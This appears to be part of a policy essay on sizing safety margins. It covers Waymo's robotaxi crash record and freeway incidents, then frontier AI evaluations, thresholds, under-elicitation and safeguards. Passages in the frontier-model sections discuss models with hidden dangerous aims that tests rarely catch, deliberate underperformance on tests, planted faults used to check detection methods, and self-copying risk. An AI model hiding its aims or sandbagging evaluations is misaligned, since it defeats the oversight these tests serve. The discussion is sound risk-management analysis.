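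Another objection is that nobody can tell in advance whether a vehicle is 10 percent safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to check. In practice, a rule of "10 percent better" would mean "predicted to be 10 percent better". Suppose the true death rate follows a lognormal distribution whose median is the predicted rate, with a 5 percent chance of being more than 10 times that rate. A vehicle that engineers predict to be 10 percent safer than people then has a 47 percent chance of being more dangerous than people, compared with 5 percent for a vehicle they predict to be 10 times safer. With predictions that poor, Koopman's factor of 10 for uncertainty is about the right size, and it is the same kind of margin that structural engineers calculate.

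Koopman and Michael Wagner have also proposed "positive trust balance", a way to launch without statistical proof. A company would need a reasonable amount of testing, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture, and it would have to track its vehicles closely after launch and fix problems quickly. The regulator would accept less confidence at the start in return for stricter monitoring. This approach strengthens the reasons for believing the prediction rather than improving the prediction itself, so it could help with kinds of error that a numerical margin would miss. But it relies on outsiders judging a company's safety culture, which is much harder than counting crashes.

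### What Waymo's record proves

Waymo compares its crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash regardless of fault. The first two columns of numbers below come from its published reductions. The last column is the human figure, treated as exact, divided by the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's count.

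| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Measured improvement | Improvement shown with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 times | 4.9 times |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 5.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 times | 7.5 times |

The reduction in injury crashes is 82 percent. If the comparison is fair, the fleet is clearly safer than human drivers on all three measures, but it has not shown a tenfold improvement on any of them. A regulator that required a tenfold reduction in injury crashes would have kept these cars off the road. If people had driven the same miles, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes.

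Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Only three of the crashes it counted caused a serious injury or worse, so at most three could have been fatal. If none was, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were, the upper bound is about 2.9. The record on deaths alone is therefore compatible with a fleet much safer than people and, depending on those three crashes, with one considerably worse.

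A 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is good indirect evidence that a fleet would not cause more deaths, but this inference assumes that deaths fall along with serious injuries. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. They also mention disruptions that affect hundreds of cars at once, such as a power outage that turns off traffic signals. A record of separate, unrelated crashes may show no sign of these risks.

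The injury figure also depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and adds them back. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The estimate for serious crashes is not adjusted this way.

New cars also have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, which could make the software look better than it is. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo checked for this using insurance claims from about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

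The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The reduction was 68 percent for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police.

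Researchers had to judge which crashes belonged in the second group. Until a rule change in 2025, self-driving companies had to report even minor incidents as crashes. The researchers decided that only 22 percent of 736 crashes from all the companies combined met the standard. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, where human drivers would have had about 200. If they excluded too many crashes and the correct count for Waymo was twice as high, its cars would still have had about 36 percent fewer than human drivers.

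### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to analyze separately. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

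CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo had already issued a recall for this kind of problem, after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides for the second time in 2026.

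Two more recalls followed within days. They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals but was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

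The lack of injuries is weak evidence that these incidents were harmless. If one in ten such incursions injured a worker, three in a row would end without an injury 73 percent of the time. But people also drive into closed lanes, so a fair comparison would need the human rate. That rate is hard to establish because an incursion without a crash often leaves no record.

Requiring a larger reduction in crashes would probably not have prevented this. The company could have halved its injury rate on city streets without improving how its cars handled lane closures. California limited the cars' driving on the roads where they had a known problem and let them keep driving elsewhere, much as supporters of staged deployment would recommend.

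Koopman has come to put more weight on problems of this kind. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a country where automated vehicles cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that. He therefore requires more than a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human drivers. Vehicles should also drive defensively, obey traffic laws, avoid shifting danger onto particular groups, and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. A good result on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

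Koopman now says that once a vehicle's crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers, deployment should not wait for the rate to improve further. This is compatible with his factors of 10, which are targets for a designer who does not yet know the crash rate and so needs a margin for prediction errors. Once the rate is known, that margin is no longer needed.

### New cities and new software

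A company that has proved its vehicles safe in one city will want credit for that in the next. Waymo's data from Atlanta, the newest city in its analysis, are encouraging. Its cars had about 7 injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 56. Even at the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's count, the reduction would be about 76 percent.

Its injury rates are also fairly similar from city to city, from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Human rates vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, the cars' improvement over human drivers just reaches tenfold in San Francisco but is less than threefold in Los Angeles. A regulator who required a fixed multiple of human safety would be strictest in the places where people already drive most safely. A limit on crashes per mile would avoid that, though someone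 would have to choose the limit.

Results can differ more when researchers count different crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, while IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more, though from a small sample. The IIHS figures cover an earlier period and include crashes without injuries, so they do not contradict Waymo's. A regulator deciding how much credit to give for experience elsewhere should look at both.

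Software updates are a harder problem because each one changes the driver in every car. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, arguing that separating them would leave too little data on each. Before releasing a version, it relies on simulations, other tests and a safety case. The 271 million combined miles show that this process has worked well on average, which is a reason to trust the next version, but they are weaker evidence about that version than the same number of miles driven by it would be.

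If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes on city streets, four weeks of driving would probably be enough to reveal it. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about 21 injury crashes in that time instead of 11. An alarm that went off at 17 would catch the bad update about 86 percent of the time and give a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. A doubled death rate would be far harder to notice, because even at the average human rate, the expected number of deaths in those four weeks would be only about 0.17. Releasing an update to a few cars first would reduce the harm but lengthen the wait for evidence.

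### Should the margin shrink as miles accumulate?

Part of the safety margin shrinks automatically as evidence accumulates. The table shows how far below the human rate a fleet's observed injury or death rate must be to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. The human injury rate comes from Waymo's analysis and the death rate from Kalra and Paddock.

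| Miles driven | Reduction needed in injury crashes | Reduction needed in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | no result passes |
| 10 million | 28% | no result passes |
| 100 million | 9% | no result passes |
| 275 million | 5% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 54% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 17% |

Waymo has now driven enough miles that the margin for sampling uncertainty is almost zero for injuries, but it is still near its maximum for deaths. A regulator shouldn't reduce both margins at the same rate just because the total mileage is large.

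Freeway miles should be counted separately. If people die half as often per mile on freeways as on the average road, a fleet would need to drive about 550 million freeway miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers there. City miles are some evidence of freeway safety, since the cars use the same sensors and much of the same software, but the construction closures are a reason to give those miles much less weight.

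Developers can build this kind of discount into their own estimates. *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* (Smith) describes a risk model at Kodiak, a driverless-truck company, in which a lack of evidence about a situation counts against the truck. The company can improve its estimate by testing that situation, much as a foundry can earn a lower casting factor by cutting up its castings. Kodiak designed the model itself, so a regulator would want to check its assumptions before relying on it.

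Outsiders can't yet make a similar calculation for most of the industry, because companies have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. A regulator willing to reduce the safety margin as evidence accumulates could start by requiring companies that want the reduction to report their mileage by road type and software version.

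## Frontier AI models: how margins are set when tests are immature

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Regulators can count Waymo's crashes, but nobody wants to wait and count some of the harms feared from these models, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Developers therefore test whether a model has the dangerous ability, and much of their evidence for safety consists of tests that the model failed. But a model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, which evaluators call under-elicitation, so a low score may understate what the model could do for a more determined user.

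### The EU's margin without a number

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

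Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer generally divides each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about three things:

- the source of the risk, since a model's abilities may improve after the assessment
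- the assessment, which may suffer from under-elicitation or belong to a type that has been inaccurate before
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

Under Measure 4.2, the developer can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for that finding, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

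The code gives no size or unit for the margin, and it allows developers to describe a risk in words, such as "moderate". An engineer can divide the strength of old concrete by 1.35, but a developer can't apply a numerical factor like that to a verbal rating. A developer that uses tiers could instead apply the next tier's safeguards before its model reaches that tier, though it would still have to decide how early.

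The drafters had little evidence for choosing a number, so leaving it out was probably sensible. But this means each developer proposes its own margin, and the AI Office has to judge whether it is appropriate. Although the experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The margin also isn't meant to replace good testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires testing methods that minimize under-elicitation (failing to bring out a model's full capabilities) and match what potential misusers could do, for example by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

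### Stricter safeguards when a developer isn't sure

Some early company policies did set margins in a measurable unit, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. It aimed to make its warning tests sensitive enough to leave a sixfold buffer before a dangerous ability appeared. The effective compute of a model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, and by another 50 percent while the evaluators worked, without exceeding the buffer. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase.

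These buffers protect against growth between tests. They help much less if the tests can't show whether a model is dangerous today. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to with every earlier model. So it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, including filters aimed at a narrow set of weapons-related questions and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

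In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the company planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

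In all of these cases, the companies responded to weak evidence by releasing the model and restricting what people could do with it, rather than requiring a better test result first. A regulator might similarly let clinics use System B if a nurse checked its advice. This is a reasonable response to a test that can't give a clear answer, because the filters work whether or not the model is as dangerous as feared.

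A developer that relies on safeguards still has to decide where to set the bar for them. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. But attackers learn from one another and will try methods the testers never thought of, so the developer would need some margin here too.

### Thresholds too vague to have a margin

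*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies "often fail to incorporate safety margins" of the kind the EU code requires. It does not say how many companies or which ones, so this is weaker evidence than a count would be.

An earlier assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why margins might be missing. It scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share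 of attempts that may get past them.

A developer can't stay a set distance below a threshold it hasn't defined. One of the cyber thresholds collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it is numerical. The startup Magic set one of its limits at the point where a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Magic could easily set a margin for that threshold, for example by acting when the cost has fallen by a factor of five.

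Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. A company that adopted, for every criterion, the best practice already in use would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy replaced its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading companies' approaches to cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", OpenAI's described particular abilities, and Anthropic had none.

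### When the confidence interval crosses the threshold

Researchers have proposed several ways to size the margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) starts with the confidence interval. A developer could require either the average result or the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends that the developer run a larger study.

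Suppose a company decides that its model must not raise people's chance of completing a difficult laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. It gives the task to 100 volunteers, and 15 of the 50 with the model succeed, compared with 12 of the 50 without it. The measured increase of 6 points is within the limit, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound is about 21 points. If the measured increase stayed at 6 points, the company would need about 660 people in each group to bring the bound down to 10.

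The rule leaves open what the company can do during the larger study. Releasing the model would defeat the purpose, and waiting for the results could take months. The company could also apply the stricter safeguards until the study is finished, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

Tests of hacking ability show how wide the intervals can be. Anterola and colleagues reported how often several models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The bounds in the table come from applying the exact binomial formula to those results, at 95 percent confidence on each side.

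| Model | Release | Attacks completed | Lower bound on the true rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 4% | 51% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of both Claude Opus models as below 5 percent, but establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take 59 failed attacks in a row. They propose applying stricter safeguards once the lower bound on the success rate is above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one lucky run. But any success puts the lower bound above zero, so the rule is equivalent to applying the safeguards after a single completed attack.

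Their lower-bound rule also requires safeguards only once tests prove that a model is dangerous. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would complete none of ten attacks about 60 percent of the time, and the rule would then require no safeguards. A rule based on the upper bound would instead require the developer to keep testing until the results proved the model safe.

Running the same test more times would not correct for under-elicitation. In the research that Anterola and colleagues cite, results improved by up to 59 percent when testers raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, with no sign of leveling off. If a model completed 10 steps with the smaller budget and 16 with the larger one, a developer worried about attackers with a billion tokens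 could add another six steps as a margin. Like the model factor for satellites, this margin would have a unit and a reason behind it. It would not cover attackers who have better tools, or a model that deliberately does badly on tests.

Raman and colleagues also want the thresholds set early, at a "substantial" increase in risk instead of a severe one. For models whose weights a company plans to publish, they suggest a limit halfway to the ability of a human expert, since nobody can recall the weights after release. But they warn against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, partly because that would punish companies for running sensitive tests.

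### A limit derived from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues derive part of their cyber analysis from the harm a model would be expected to add. For each type of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They total the results with AI and the results without it, then multiply the difference by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers. It would be less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and could be more than 1 for published weights.

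The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Under the central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion a year (calculated from the reported limits). To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's AI safety law, the company would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level.

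The $500 billion estimate has a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A regulator who added a margin for this one input by using the top of that range would allow only about 0.75 percent of public access, half the limit given by the $500 billion estimate. Using the bottom of the range would give a limit of about 7.5 percent.

The figures are illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves. The $1 billion in the California law also refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of attacks. The more reliable result is their list of what a company would have to measure to support a claim of limited access, such as how often its identity checks accept the wrong people and how often misuse gets past its monitoring.

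For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to derive any limit, so nobody can yet calculate a margin. This gap is serious because biological risk was the reason for the companies' precautionary decisions about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

Jackson and colleagues would represent the uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence comes in. For phishing, the network might include how many criminals adopt a model and how much more convincing their messages become. Analysts can see the assumptions in a network and which ones matter most, but experts still have to supply many of the probabilities.

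### Buffers modeled on bank capital

Banks must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans. Mehta proposes a similar system for models that AI companies use internally. A riskier or less tested model would face more testing and tighter restrictions. One of the measures is

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it as a research agent. An assessor scores its autonomy at 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach at 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. Multiplying the operations by both scores gives a best estimate of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The regulator uses the upper end of both ranges instead, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the model falls into that tier only because its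 scores are uncertain.

Multiplying two cautious figures can exaggerate the margin, as with the EPA's factors of 10. If the two scores are independent and their uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the combined upper figure is about 5.4 × 10²⁵, which would still put the model just inside the strictest tier.

Mehta wants secrecy to count against a company, and attributes the result to the company's partial disclosure of the tools its agent can use. But disclosing more about the tools would not be enough here, because even if the assessor knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper figure for reach would give 5.25 × 10²⁵. The company would also have to narrow the range for reach, perhaps by documenting which other systems depend on the agent's work.

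The testing requirement gives more credit for hours worked by testers with more independence and access to the model. In the example, the company's own testers spent 1,200 hours on the model, contractors spent 400 and a government institute spent 80. After Mehta's discounts, those 1,680 hours count as only 588 of the 1,000 required. The company's staff would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference. Contractors would need about 840, or 590 if the company gave them full access to the model's internals. Until the requirement is met, the company could not give the agent more users or tools, or let it write to the system that feeds the company's products.

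All of these scores and cutoffs are placeholders, and Mehta acknowledges that the result could look more rigorous than it is. Bank capital can also pay for a loss even if the bank completely misjudged the risk, which hours of testing cannot do. The restrictions on the agent are closer to bank capital in this respect, since they limit the damage from problems that no tester found.

### Models that are safe because they can't do much

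According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier models typically argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers are least prepared to support the third argument. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 policies, and the median score for plans to show that a powerful model would stay under control was only 6 percent. A developer may therefore have to rely mostly on the argument that its model lacks dangerous abilities.

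The argument from limited ability can be sound even when there is little evidence about a model's aims, because a model would need both dangerous aims and high capability to cause a catastrophe on its own. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 1 percent chance that it could carry them out. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 1,000. If the evidence about aims stays the same but a later model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 20. The argument therefore stops holding as models improve, and a company that relied on it would presumably have to list greater capability among the conditions that Measure 7.2 asks for.

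A stricter passing score on the existing tests would do little to replace that argument. Suppose a well-behaved model gets a clean result 95 percent of the time, and a model with dangerous aims gets one 80 percent of the time because the tests rarely catch it. A clean result then lowers the chance of dangerous aims only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. If the tests caught nine out of ten such models, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.2 percent.

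The most useful requirement is one on the tests. Before releasing a much more capable model, a company could be required to show that its methods find problems that other researchers have deliberately trained into models. If the methods found all 29 planted problems, the company would have 95 percent confidence in a detection rate of at least 90 percent, provided that real problems resemble the planted ones. A company that can't meet this standard could still use the model under tight restrictions, but it should treat a clean test result as only a weak reason to relax them.

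### Who has to prove what?

People also disagree about whether AI law should depend on proof of danger or proof of safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasts of human extinction from AI are not based on comparable past cases or an accepted theory. They think governments should not use such forecasts to justify restrictive policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, saying it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

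*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, replies to calls for more evidence by pointing out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar calls to delay regulation. It argues that governments that act only on proven harm will neglect risks nobody has studied, and that the companies best placed to study those risks have a reason not to. The paper wants the first rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document risks and give outsiders access.

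Cohere's safety policy shows how missing evidence can work in a developer's favor. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company excludes the risk of models copying themselves, partly because research on it is immature. The research may be immature, but that is equally a reason to be unsure that the risk is small.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that they have considered all the important threats and brought out the model's full ability. Developers who could not do this would have to halt development. Barnett and Thiergart also think that many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present, so the rule could stop much of frontier AI development immediately. They may regard that as the right outcome, but it is a much larger step than adding a margin.

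The EU code falls between these. Its preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and developers must justify releasing a model. But they write the justification themselves and choose their own safety margin. California also moved toward producing evidence in 2025, when Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

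### What waiting for better tests would cost

Delaying a general-purpose model postpones all its uses, including medical research, programming and education, even though the danger may involve only a few of them. People can keep using older models in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement, but even a few months can matter when models are improving quickly.

Suppose a new model would be worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the one it replaces. If it is as dangerous as the model in Anterola and colleagues' example, public access would add about $5.6 billion a month in harm from cyberattacks. Delaying release by a month would be worthwhile only if the chance that the model is that dangerous were above about 18 percent. If limiting the model's hacking abilities to vetted users would prevent nearly all the harm and lose only 2 percent of the benefit, that restriction would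 be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.4 percent.

Evidence much too weak to justify a delay can therefore still justify narrow safeguards, which supports how Anthropic and OpenAI handled their uncertain cases. The EU code similarly encourages safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. Narrow safeguards lose their advantage over a delay if they don't work, or if the company publishes the model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

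Caution can also reduce competition. Mehta notes that expensive requirements can protect large companies because only they can afford to comply, and suggests making the burden proportional to a model's capabilities. A small company with a much weaker model would then face few requirements, but one that built a frontier model would still need the full set of tests.

The break-even figures of 18 and 0.4 percent depend on an estimate of harm that exists only for cyberattacks, so a regulator would have to use judgment to choose between a delay and a safeguard for biological weapons. The worst biological attacks could kill so many people that even a small chance of one would outweigh a month of benefits, so a regulator who doubted the safeguards would have good reason to wait.
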